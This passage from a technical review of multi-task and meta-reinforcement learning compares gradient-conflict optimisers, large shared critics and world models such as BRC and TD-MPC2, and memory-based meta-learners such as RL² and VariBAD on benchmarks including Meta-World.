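These changes have little to do with conflicting gradients, and the special optimisers were trained with them too. Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum with PCGrad, MGDA, GradDrop and two methods that weight the losses at random. MGDA looks for a direction that improves every task, while GradDrop randomly removes parts of gradients whose signs disagree. None of these methods was significantly better than the plain sum on MT10 or MT50. PCGrad had a slightly higher average on MT50, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. Another optimiser, IMTL, crashed in every run.

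An MT50 run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and about nine days with PCGrad. MGDA and GradDrop also took more than a week. The MT50 runs reused the settings from MT10 without further tuning. Tuning on MT50 would have taken much less time for the plain sum than for the other methods.

Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did badly in the PCGrad paper because that experiment did not normalise rewards. Their tests suggest that normalisation matters, since results with the older method varied considerably with one of its settings. The evidence for the actor penalty is weaker, because the penalty raised the average on both task sets but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

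### Are the special optimisers regularisers?

Kurin and colleagues propose that these optimisers work partly as regularisers, reducing overfitting. They give two reasons. First, some of the optimisers can stop before they have minimised the total loss. MGDA stops at any point where some weighted average of the task gradients is zero, even if their plain sum is not. With two tasks, PCGrad stops when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Second, random projection orders and random masks add noise to training, which often reduces overfitting.

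Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the task weights at every step. In the example above, its update (0.5, 1.5) equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1). The task with the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. They suspect that this partly evens out differences in return scale on MT50, in which case PopArt could do the same with far less computation.

The experimental support comes from CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to recognise. Without other regularisation, the special optimisers delayed overfitting much as an L2 penalty did. Training on the plain sum of the task losses led to overfitting sooner, but its best result during training was about as good. A version of GradDrop that ignored the signs of the gradients also matched the original, which was designed to resolve disagreements in sign.

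The regularisation account has less support in reinforcement learning, because the CelebA tests used labelled images. A multi-task agent also gathers new data as it trains, and it is usually tested on the tasks it trained on, so overfitting means something different. Kurin and colleagues call regularisation only a partial explanation, and add that their computing budget limited tuning and that the plain sum of task losses may do worse in some settings.

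### Tuned weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion for supervised learning but explained it differently. They trained models to translate from English into two languages and varied each language's share of the training data, which traced a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two. PCGrad, MGDA and other multi-task optimisers produced models on that curve but never beyond it. In most runs, the task weights implied by these optimisers hardly changed, so using them was much like training on a fixed weighted sum of the task losses.

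Equal weights were not always best, however. With French and the much smaller Romanian dataset, a weighted sum gave better results on both languages than any special optimiser. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that these optimisers regularise well. They think earlier papers reported gains largely because the baselines had not been tuned enough. Results varied six to seven times as much across just three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds, so averaging over several seeds would not reveal insufficient tuning.

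Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that time to train a deeper network improved every trade-off between tasks, which none of the specialised optimisers did. Xin and colleagues leave open whether these results hold in reinforcement learning, and their search over task weights would be impractical with 50 tasks.

### Does gradient conflict predict failure?

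Many researchers still treat gradient conflict as a central problem. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), for example, attributes sudden drops in performance to it when one world model is used for many tasks. The most direct evidence in reinforcement learning that conflict is linked to poor performance comes from the PCGrad paper, which tracked two Meta-World tasks, reaching and pressing a button, through early training. Conflict combined with gradients of unequal size was common until PCGrad began to learn the second task, and less common after that. This fits the theory that conflict hinders learning, but the conflict could also have declined because the agent was learning.

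Joshi and colleagues found more conflict in the critic than in the actor. Replacing the critic's estimates with actual returns from complete episodes raised success on MT50 from 63% to 74%. This shows that the critic was a bottleneck, but the change removes all errors in the critic's estimates, not only those due to conflict. They also conclude that resolving conflict helps consistently, but the MT50 scores do not support this for PCGrad. FAMO did much better by reweighting the tasks, without computing separate gradients or removing conflicts. This result and those from PopArt suggest that unequal task scales are a more important cause than conflict.

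Reproducibility is also a problem. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) notes that another group could not reproduce the strong MT10 result of NashMTL, an optimiser that treats the choice of update as a bargaining problem between tasks.

Using partly separate networks for different tasks reduces the measured conflict between them. *MoE-Loco* (2025) trained a robot to walk on two or four legs and found that mixing several expert networks in the policy greatly reduced conflict, especially between two-legged and four-legged tasks. *T3S* (2026) combines a similar idea with scheduling. Learned masks select the features that each task uses, and the agent practises more often on tasks that are lagging behind, such as peg insertion early in training. Either the masks or the scheduling could help even if conflict is not the cause of failure.

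Measured gradient conflict can also be misleading. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found, in supervised chemistry, that similar gradients were a good sign of related tasks when both tasks used the same molecules, but became a steadily weaker sign as the overlap between their samples shrank. Reinforcement learning tasks usually visit different states, so their gradients may oppose each other partly because the data differ, rather than because the tasks conflict.

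The amount of conflict also varies with the model and the training method. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflict is common in small language models but rare in large ones. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning causes less conflict in language models than training on example answers.

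## Larger networks and more tasks

Designs such as PaCo and MOORE change how a network shares its parameters (its weights), but they usually add parameters too. Their advantage over a plain network could therefore come from size alone. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making a plain network as large as the specialised ones.

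### Plain networks of equal size

The plain network had three hidden layers and a separate output head for each task. McLean and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic on MT10 and MT50, with 2 million steps per task. They widened its layers to give it about as many parameters as, but no more than, soft modularisation, PaCo or MOORE. At each size, the plain network equalled or beat the specialised design. They compared interquartile means (the average of the middle half of the results) over ten runs per method. Widening the network further improved results somewhat, with diminishing returns, but adding a fourth layer gave no further improvement.

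The evidence is fairly strong because McLean and colleagues ran every design themselves with the same main settings. On MT50, their versions of PaCo and MOORE scored within two points of the published results. On MT10, though, their MOORE reached 83.2%, compared with 88.7% in the original paper. They also left out some extra training techniques, such as PaCo's resetting of weights, so they compared the architectures rather than the complete methods.

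Extra parameters might also explain why MOORE outperformed a plain network with separate heads in the tests by Joshi and colleagues, although those tests used PPO, which may respond differently to network size.

The critic benefited more than the actor from the added size. On MT10, McLean and colleagues started with an actor and a critic, each with layers 1,024 units wide. Shrinking the actor to 400 or 200 units made little difference, but shrinking the critic to either width reduced success substantially. They suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it must estimate the value of actions in every task. All these scores are for training tasks, so they don't show whether a larger network also helps with unseen ones.

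### Plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning as its data and targets change. One sign of losing it is a growing share of dormant neurons, which output almost nothing whatever the input. On MT10, wider networks had more dormant neurons, up to the largest width tested, 4,096 units per layer. On MT50, networks of the same widths had almost none. A test with 25 tasks supported this pattern.

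McLean and colleagues think that much of a large network goes unused when it trains on ten tasks, and that less goes unused with fifty. Their evidence is indirect because they counted inactive neurons but did not test how well the networks learned additional tasks. On MT10, the wider networks had higher success rates despite their inactive neurons.

Adding tasks may not protect plasticity when the tasks differ a lot. All Meta-World tasks use the same arm and workspace and reward partial progress. *One Model for All Tasks* reports that loss of plasticity often slows learning when a world model trains on a broad mix of tasks.

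### How BRC scales the critic

Ordinary value networks often perform worse as they grow. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) combines three changes that let a critic grow to about a billion parameters. The method, BRC, adds these changes to an existing algorithm, such as soft actor-critic for robots.

The critic consists of two residual blocks. Each block adds its output to its input, so information can pass through even before the block has learned anything useful. The blocks use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard average and spread. Nauman and colleagues enlarged the critic by widening these blocks from 256 units (about 1 million parameters) to 8,192 units (about 1 billion).

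BRC also changes what the critic predicts. An ordinary critic predicts the return as a single number and trains on the squared error, so tasks with large returns produce large updates. BRC's critic assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns. If the list were 0, 1, 2, …, 10, a target return of 6.3 would become a 70% probability of 6 and a 30% probability of 7. The critic then minimises the cross-entropy

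−Σ tᵢ log pᵢ,

where tᵢ is the target probability of the i-th value and pᵢ is the critic's own estimate. The training signal to each output unit is pᵢ − tᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a task cannot dominate just because its rewards are large. Returns must stay within the fixed list, however, so BRC also scales each task's rewards by the largest return seen in that task so far. PopArt's normalisation has a similar purpose.

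Finally, BRC gives each task a learned vector, called an embedding, in place of a one-hot label. Training the critic adjusts the embeddings along with the network's weights. In a set of 80 tasks with 12 robot bodies, tasks with similar bodies ended up with similar embeddings. On nine humanoid tasks, embeddings worked better than separate heads at every network size tested.

Nauman and colleagues tried every combination of the three changes on the same nine tasks. Removing any one of them reduced performance, and the larger critic accounted for about 62% of the total improvement. Gradient conflicts also became less common as the critic grew, so a large enough network may not need methods such as PCGrad.

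### BRC on its training tasks

The experiments cover 283 tasks from five benchmarks, including robot arms, humanoids, a dexterous hand and Atari games. Each task set had its own agent, and the largest set contained 85 tasks. Single-task agents stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while multi-task agents kept improving beyond 250 million. The billion-parameter agent trained on a set of 80 tasks.

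On 20 tasks for a humanoid with dexterous hands, one BRC agent matched the best single-task agents with one-fortieth as many gradient updates. Each update trains the network on many tasks at once, so for the same amount of experience per task, the BRC agent makes one-twentieth as many updates as 20 separate agents. The remaining factor of two comes from needing only about half as much experience. The reduction in computation was well below 40-fold because the agent's batches were four times the usual size.

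Nauman and colleagues also trained agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks. All the agents learned to walk, climb stairs and cross slopes, and those trained on more tasks performed better on these three. The effect was strongest in the largest networks. Each agent had the same amount of experience per task, so the improvement must have come from the additional tasks.

Whether tasks share a robot body seems to matter. Training on several tasks together usually helped when they used the same robot, but mixing different robots helped only in some cases. When there was no benefit, BRC still learned, but slightly more slowly.

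Nauman and colleagues took scores for rival methods, including PCGrad, PaCo and TD-MPC2, from earlier papers where possible. Those papers may have used different benchmark versions, training budgets or amounts of tuning, so BRC's lead may not come entirely from its design. The comparison between single-task and multi-task BRC is more reliable because the same group ran both with largely the same settings.

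### BRC on unseen tasks

To test transfer, Nauman and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained BRC agents separately on 15 held-out tasks from Meta-World and two humanoid benchmarks. These agents learned faster than agents trained from scratch. They also did better than agents that started with random weights and the recorded pretraining data, so the pretrained weights were more useful than the data used to train them.

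More varied pretraining seemed to help too. Agents pretrained on six humanoid tasks did better than those pretrained on three when they moved on to running, jumping hurdles and walking through a maze. But the six-task agents had twice as much experience in total, so the test does not separate the effect of variety from that of more data. The nine-task agents could not be included because they had already trained on the three test tasks. Larger networks also transferred better.

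In another test, a simulated hand that had learned to manipulate 85 shapes had to manipulate 29 new ones. With all the network's weights fixed, the method used only 300 transitions for each shape to choose the best of the 85 existing embeddings, and the agent then succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even a randomly chosen embedding worked fairly well, which suggests that much of the skill did not depend on the exact shape. Manipulating a new shape is a variation of a familiar task, so this result does not show that the hand could learn a new kind of task as easily.

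### TD-MPC2

Larger networks can also learn better models of how tasks work. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, trained single world models on 80 tasks, 50 from Meta-World and 30 from the DeepMind Control Suite. TD-MPC2 chooses each action as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current state and the task's embedding into a list of numbers.
2. A planner proposes many short sequences of actions, and the world model predicts what each would lead to.
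3. The planner scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the critic's estimate of the return after the last step.
4. It proposes new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process a few times.
5. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the next state.

The robots have different numbers of sensors and joints, so TD-MPC2 pads shorter inputs and outputs with zeros and ignores the unused actions.

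The 80-task models learned entirely from recorded data. Hansen and colleagues first trained 240 single-task agents and saved their experience, 545 million transitions that ranged from random to expert behaviour, then trained models of five sizes on it. The score averages success rates in Meta-World and returns in the Control Suite, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Parameters | Score on the 80 training tasks | Training time on one graphics card |
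|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 | 3.7 days |
| 5 million | 49.5 | 4.2 days |
| 19 million | 57.1 | 5.3 days |
| 48 million | 68.0 | 12 days |
| 317 million | 70.6 | 33 days |

Hansen and colleagues see no sign that the largest models have reached their limit, but the gains shrink as the models grow. Increasing the size from 5 to 48 million parameters added 18.5 points, while increasing it from 48 to 317 million added only 2.6 and nearly tripled the training time. These times don't include training the 240 agents that produced the data.

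To test transfer to unseen tasks, they trained a 19-million-parameter model on 70 tasks and fine-tuned it separately on each of ten others. After 20,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. That is only 20 episodes in the Control Suite or 100 in Meta-World, so the result concerns early learning. Because each new task had its own fine-tuned agent, this approach avoids the forgetting that Shen and colleagues faced when they added ten tasks to one model.

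Nauman and colleagues compared BRC with TD-MPC2 on the same 80 tasks. A billion-parameter BRC agent that gathered its own experience matched TD-MPC2's final score with almost 100 times less data. When BRC learned from the recorded dataset instead, it did slightly worse than TD-MPC2. BRC's advantage therefore seems to come largely from acting and seeing the results.

### Two hundred tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extended this approach to an agent that gathers its own experience on 200 tasks. Its benchmark, MMBench, combines ten groups of tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and arcade games. The agent, Newt, is a version of TD-MPC2 with 20 million parameters. For each task, it receives a written instruction, which a pretrained language model turns into numbers. Unlike a one-hot label, an instruction can describe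 a task that was absent from training.

Newt first learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, then practises all the tasks together for 100 million steps. Its average score was 0.438, on a scale where 1 is roughly full performance, and multi-task versions of PPO and TD3 scored lower. Without instructions, the score fell to 0.371. Larger networks and batches also helped, up to a point.

Newt's results varied widely between groups of tasks. On Atari and two other groups, it often did no better than an agent that only imitated the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that these tasks have too little in common with the rest. Newt's count of training steps also excludes the training behind the demonstrations, which came from 200 single-task agents that had practised for a total of 1 billion steps, ten times as many as Newt.

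On 20 unseen tasks, some of them with new robot bodies, Newt had an average zero-shot score of 0.192, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task, without demonstrations, it reached 0.868, while an agent trained from scratch reached 0.480. Newt's fine-tuned score is far above its average on its training tasks, probably because the unseen tasks were easier and a separate copy was fine-tuned for each. The comparison with training from scratch is therefore more informative, and it shows that Newt learned the new tasks much faster.

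The written instructions sometimes made zero-shot performance worse. When Newt had to push unfamiliar objects, it succeeded 0.3% of the time if the instruction used the object's correct name and 21% of the time if it said "cube", a word from Newt's training. For picking up objects, the success rates were 10.5% with the correct name and 0% with "cube". Newt was trained with only one fixed instruction for each of 200 tasks, so it had little chance to learn what individual words meant.

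### Is planning necessary?

Newt combines a learned world model, planning, demonstrations and a large shared network, so its overall score does not show which parts matter. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Newt with MR.Q, which learns to predict the next state and reward but uses those predictions only to train its encoder. An ordinary actor chooses MR.Q's actions without planning.

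MR.Q learned faster than Newt on the full set of 200 tasks, scoring 0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps, but their final scores were similar. The main experiments lasted 10 million steps, a tenth of the number originally used to train Newt. In some longer runs of up to 50 million steps, MR.Q still matched or beat Newt. Planning therefore seems unnecessary to match Newt's performance on these training tasks, at least in runs of these lengths.

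Both agents then fine-tuned on 28 held-out tasks, one at a time:

| Agent | Zero-shot | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Newt | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

MR.Q had the higher average, although it won on only 17 of the 28 tasks. Because both agents were pretrained, this test does not measure how much pretraining helped.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that prediction improves the features the network learns. They support this with an experiment that removes the predictive encoder from MR.Q, leaving TD3, which takes the raw state and the encoded instruction as input. This version did worse than MR.Q in three of four task groups and about as well in the fourth, and its critic had many more dormant neurons. It still matched or beat Newt in all four groups, so a well-tuned simple agent can be competitive even when much of its critic is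 inactive.

### One world model for many Atari games

Atari is a harder test of sharing because the games have little in common. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on 26 games, with 100,000 steps per game. Their model, MoW, groups games whose gradients are similar early in training and gives each group its own image encoder. It then uses each game's embedding to select several expert networks, which predict what will happen next, and passes their outputs through a network that all the games share.

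MoW, which was trained on many games, averaged 110.4% of human performance, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate models of an earlier type called STORM. MoW needed about half the storage, 973 MB against 1,978 MB. *One Model for All Tasks* also reports a mixed result on 26 Atari games. Its multi-task agent had a higher mean score than separate single-task agents but a lower median, so large gains on a minority of games may have raised the mean.

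A single STORM model shared by all the games failed to learn effectively, even with task embeddings and several image encoders. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for MoW's specialised design. But an ordinary STORM model takes up only about 76 MB, so MoW's advantage over the shared model could come partly from its greater size, as McLean and colleagues found with specialised networks on Meta-World.

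Zhang and colleagues also report that MoW reached 74.5% success on MT50 after 15 million steps, using only camera images. They compare this with MOORE's published 72.9%, which took 100 million steps and used exact object positions as input. However, MoW had 500 steps to complete each task and MOORE had 150, so the scores are not directly comparable. MoW's result still shows that one world model can learn many of the 50 training tasks from images with relatively little experience.

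## Meta-learning with memory

The searching agent in the ten-door example has to remember which doors it has tried and use that memory to choose the next one. Meta-learning with memory trains a network to do both, so that it can adapt to a new task in context, without changing its weights.

### How RL² works

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, proposed nearly the same method at about the same time. Both use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. Training in RL² works as follows:

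1. Draw a task from the training distribution and clear the hidden state.
2. At each step, give the network the current state, its previous action, the reward for that action, and a flag that shows whether the episode has just ended.
3. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action.
4. When an episode ends, restart the same task but keep the hidden state.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, end the trial and draw a new task.
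6. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that the total reward over each trial increases.

The last step makes exploration worthwhile. An agent that spends its first episode searching may earn little reward then, but it can earn more over the whole trial if it uses what it found. Maximising reward over the whole trial is the meta-learning objective given earlier, with K = 0.

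The name RL² refers to one reinforcement learning algorithm inside another. People design the outer algorithm, and the inner one is whatever the network learns to carry out in its hidden state. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, performance on their bandit problems fell to chance, which showed how much the inner algorithm depends on seeing rewards.

### Bandits and small MDPs

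A bandit problem has several "arms", each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and the agent chooses one arm at a time. Researchers have studied these problems for decades, so there are strong hand-designed algorithms to compare meta-learned agents with. Thompson sampling draws a payout probability for each arm from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index gives the strategy with the best average return when pulls continue forever and later rewards count for less.

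Duan and colleagues drew each arm's reward probability uniformly from between 0 and 1. They also generated random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. The table gives average total rewards on problems generated after training. "Posterior sampling" means Thompson sampling for bandits and its extension to MDPs.

| Problem | Random actions | Posterior sampling | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
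|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random MDPs, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 138.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random MDPs, 50 episodes | 499.7 | 904.4 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| Random MDPs, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,939.5 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² does best when there are few episodes. Each of these MDPs has 140 parameters, too many to estimate from ten episodes. Duan and colleagues think that RL² learned to stop exploring sooner than the other algorithms, many of which are designed to perform well in the long run.

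RL²'s disadvantage in long trials seems to come from the outer loop, the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the network. When Duan and colleagues instead trained the same network architecture to imitate the Gittins index on the hardest bandit problem, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

Longer memory does not necessarily solve this. In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) repeated the experiment on random MDPs with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. For trials of more than about 500 steps, RL² earned a shrinking share of the best possible reward. Their method, RL³, kept improving. It runs an ordinary value-learning algorithm within each task and gives the resulting Q-values to the network as extra inputs, along with counts of the actions tried. These inputs stay the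 same size however long the trial lasts, and the Q-values become more accurate with experience.

Wang and colleagues focused more on tasks with a common structure. In one experiment, the winning probabilities of two arms always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave information about both. Networks trained on such pairs did about as well on them as the Gittins index, but they did worse than other networks on pairs of unrelated arms. As with the agent trained on doors 1 to 5, the learned search procedure was efficient because it relied on a regularity in the training tasks, and it worked less well without that regularity.

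The learned procedure can also differ from the algorithm that trained it. In another experiment, the winning probabilities changed during each task, quickly in some and slowly in others. The network gave more weight to recent results when the probabilities changed quickly, although its input did not include the rate of change.

### Mazes and pictures

Duan and colleagues also trained RL² to find a target in small 3D mazes from camera images. Each trial had two episodes in the same maze. The agent trained on 1,000 combinations of maze and target and was tested on 1,000 others. It took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and it succeeded more than 99% of the time in both. The average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8 in mazes larger than any in training.

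Over five episodes in a small maze, the agent stopped improving after the second. Its paths in the last three averaged 43 to 44 steps, slightly longer than in the second. It also sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly between runs.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar result for a maze with a fixed layout and a goal that moved between tasks. A recurrent agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such improvement.

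They also adapted a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys learned which of two objects hid food. The network saw two unfamiliar pictures. Choosing one earned a reward of 1, and choosing the other a penalty of 1. The same pair then reappeared several times, with the pictures randomly swapping sides. The first choice was a guess, but well-trained networks chose correctly from the second onwards. Training was unreliable here too. With the best settings, 43% of runs reached top performance when the network had two recurrent layers, and 26% when it had one.

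### Bayes-adaptive MDPs

The best possible strategy for such problems can be defined precisely. Suppose the agent knows the training distribution p but not which task it faces. Its belief, b, gives the probability of each task given its experience so far. In the ten-door example, b starts at 1/10 for each door. After three wrong doors, it is 0 for those three and 1/7 for each of the others.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP treats the pair (s, b) as the state, where s is the ordinary state. Rewards and transitions are averages over the tasks that the agent still considers possible, weighted by b. After each step, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′. The value of the best policy then satisfies

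V(s, b) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′, b′)].

An action can therefore be worth taking because it leads to a better-informed belief, even if its immediate reward is low. But the equation contains no bonus for information itself. Information has value only if it increases later rewards, so the optimal agent stops exploring once it would give up more reward by exploring than it could gain from the knowledge in the time left.

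In one of Wang and colleagues' bandits, for example, nine of the first ten arms pay 1 and the other pays 5. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm pays 5. The table compares the expected totals of two strategies, calculated from these payouts.

| Pulls available | Pull the eleventh arm once, then use the best arm | Try the first ten arms until one pays 5, then stay with it |
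|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11 |

The eleventh arm has a low payout but provides information, so pulling it is worthwhile only if the task allows at least one more pull to use that information. Wang and colleagues gave their network five pulls per task, and it learned the better strategy of pulling the eleventh arm exactly once.

RL² never calculates the belief b, but its training objective is the return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, so a perfectly trained network would have to keep equivalent information in its hidden state. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why the optimal policy can rarely be calculated directly: the agent usually does not know what form the rewards and dynamics take, updating the belief exactly often takes too much computation, and planning over all possible future beliefs is harder still.

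### Acting on a guess or on the whole belief

Some methods make the belief explicit by training part of the network to infer the task. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) introduced PEARL, which represents a task by a short vector z. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls PEARL a landmark among methods that infer the task, and researchers often use it as a baseline.

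PEARL adapts to a new task through a learned form of posterior sampling. It first draws z from a standard normal distribution. It keeps this z for a whole episode, and the policy acts as if the guess were right (*Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). An encoder then uses the recorded transitions to estimate a new distribution over z, from which PEARL draws its next guess.

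PEARL's policy is comparatively easy to train because it only has to act well for one z at a time. PEARL builds on soft actor-critic, so it can learn from stored experience, but its encoder trains only on recently collected data because older data would differ too much from what it receives in a new task.

The drawback of always acting on one guess is poorer exploration. In the eleven-arm bandit, an agent that does this never pulls the eleventh arm, because that arm is not the best under any hypothesis. The agent's expected total reward over five pulls is 11 instead of 20.55.

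VariBAD gives the policy the whole belief. It works as follows:

1. A recurrent encoder reads the agent's experience so far and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over a task vector m.
2. The policy receives the current state together with this mean and spread, so it can behave differently when it is uncertain.
3. During training, a decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial, including those still to come.
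4. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder, and its weights stay fixed.

The encoder and decoder learn by maximising, at each step t,

E[log p(trial | m)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the KL divergence between the current belief, qₜ, and the previous one, which discourages changes that do not improve the predictions. In Zintgraf and colleagues' experiments, the reward signal trained only the policy, not the encoder. This is the main difference from RL², in which everything the network remembers has to be learned from reward.

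*VariBAD: A Very Good Method for Bayes-Adaptive Deep RL via Meta-Learning* compared exploration strategies on a small grid with a hidden goal and 15 steps per episode. The optimal strategy sweeps through the possible cells until it finds the goal. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell, walks straight to it and then picks another, often revisiting cells along the way. From the second episode onwards, the optimal agent performed as well as an agent that knew the goal's location. VariBAD did so from the third episode, and posterior sampling needed six episodes.

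The gap depends on the task. In the ten-door example, both strategies would earn 5.5 on average, because opening a door tests only one hypothesis. Posterior sampling wastes time when a single action or route could test several hypotheses at once, or when the most informative action is not the best one under any hypothesis.

VariBAD's better exploration makes training harder because its policy has to learn what to do under every degree of uncertainty. Zintgraf and colleagues also trained it only on fresh experience, which usually takes more data than reusing old experience.

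### Well-tuned recurrent agents

Papers on specialised methods often reported that plain recurrent agents performed poorly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) suspected that the implementations were at fault. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, they tuned a recurrent agent and compared it with six specialised methods in the environments that those methods' designers had used. The recurrent agent matched or beat them in 18 of 21 environments, although most of these tested other kinds of hidden information rather than meta-learning.

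Several of the choices that mattered had little to do with memory:

- The actor and critic needed separate recurrent networks. In two simple environments, an agent with a shared network failed to learn, probably because the critic's much larger gradients dominated.
- Algorithms that reuse old experience usually worked better than the ones in earlier recurrent baselines. In one test with a four-legged robot, replacing one such algorithm (TD3) with another (soft actor-critic) raised the return from 311 to 2,124.
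- Adding past rewards to the input raised the return by about a third in one environment.
- The best length of history varied. In two environments, a history of 5 steps worked better than one of 64.

In the meta-learning tests, the recurrent agent beat versions of VariBAD in three environments, including one where a simulated cheetah had to run forwards or backwards. It lost to VariBAD when an ant-like robot or a humanoid had to find the right direction. Ni and colleagues point out that algorithms of the type they used also tend to do worse on these two tasks when the direction is visible, so memory may not be the cause of these losses.

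*Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found this evidence inconclusive, because Ni and colleagues had compared their agent with only one specialised meta-learning method and had tuned more aspects of their agent than of that method. Beck and colleagues therefore tried five learning rates for every method, with three runs each.

They also changed how memory influences the policy. A recurrent network summarises the agent's experience, and a second network, called a hypernetwork, turns this summary into the weights of a small policy network, which receives only the current state. At the start of training, the hypernetwork produces the same policy whatever the history, which keeps learning stable. Without this initialisation, performance was much worse.

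The recurrent hypernetwork learned fastest and collected the most reward on three grid-worlds. In one of these, the goal was visible only at the first step of each episode, which should have favoured methods trained to store the task explicitly. On the simulated robot tasks, the hypernetwork outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on the two with an unknown direction. It did about as well as the others when the target speed varied, and no better than the task-inference methods when 65 physical properties of a two-legged walker varied.

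Beck and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network did poorly on the robot tasks, partly because the current state reached the policy only through the memory. Giving the policy the state directly helped considerably, but the hypernetwork still did better on most tasks. The hypernetwork adds parameters, so some of its advantage could come from size, as it did for the specialised networks in multi-task learning.

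Their results on Meta-World's ML10 set are too noisy to rank the methods. The recurrent hypernetwork succeeded on 17.2% of attempts at the test tasks and VariBAD with a hypernetwork on 13.9%, but in an earlier set of three runs, the same version of VariBAD ended with returns of 32.8, 18.9 and 3.3. Together, the studies suggest that a separate objective for inferring the task is often unnecessary, but that a recurrent agent's success depends heavily on how it is built.

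### Reusing task knowledge across robot bodies

The memory of an ordinary recurrent agent mixes knowledge of the task with knowledge of the body, so a new robot usually has to repeat the whole of meta-training. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate the two. Their method, ReMAP, has three parts:

1. A simplified agent, little more than a moving mass, learns to infer its task from the last 48 steps. It must reach a position or match a speed, either forwards or backwards. It also learns to issue commands suited to the task.
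2. Each robot separately learns to follow such commands with its own joints.
3. The inference network and the command policy then work on every robot with their weights fixed. They receive the position and speed of the robot's body but no details of its joints. A small extra network learns how long each robot needs to carry out a command.

ReMAP needed about 38 million steps of experience to prepare four simulated robots with one, two or four legs. MELTS, an earlier method that learns the task and the body together, needed 160 million. Much of the training ReMAP still needed went into learning to balance. The one-legged and two-legged robots took about ten times as many rounds of training as the two four-legged robots.

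Meng and colleagues compared ReMAP's accuracy with that of other methods on one robot, the cheetah. At the end of an episode, the mean squared error in reaching a position was 0.005 for ReMAP, 2.79 for MELTS, 40.3 for RL² and 74.9 for PEARL. In matching a speed, ReMAP's error was only slightly lower than that of the next best method, at 0.157 compared with 0.190.

The comparison may favour ReMAP, because its inference network trains with labels for the four kinds of task and the rule that generates its commands uses the target value, which RL² and PEARL have to infer from rewards. The test tasks also varied only the targets within those four kinds. The clearest result is that ReMAP reduces the experience required when several robots need the same task knowledge, provided the tasks can be described without reference to the robot's body.

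### When training does not require memory

A network learns to use its memory only if doing so increases its reward on the training tasks. Duan and colleagues argue that RL² has to use its history because different tasks need different strategies and the agent cannot see which task it faces. This argument fails if the first observation reveals the task. Ni and colleagues note that when the agent can observe the task, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, and every MDP has an optimal policy that needs no memory.

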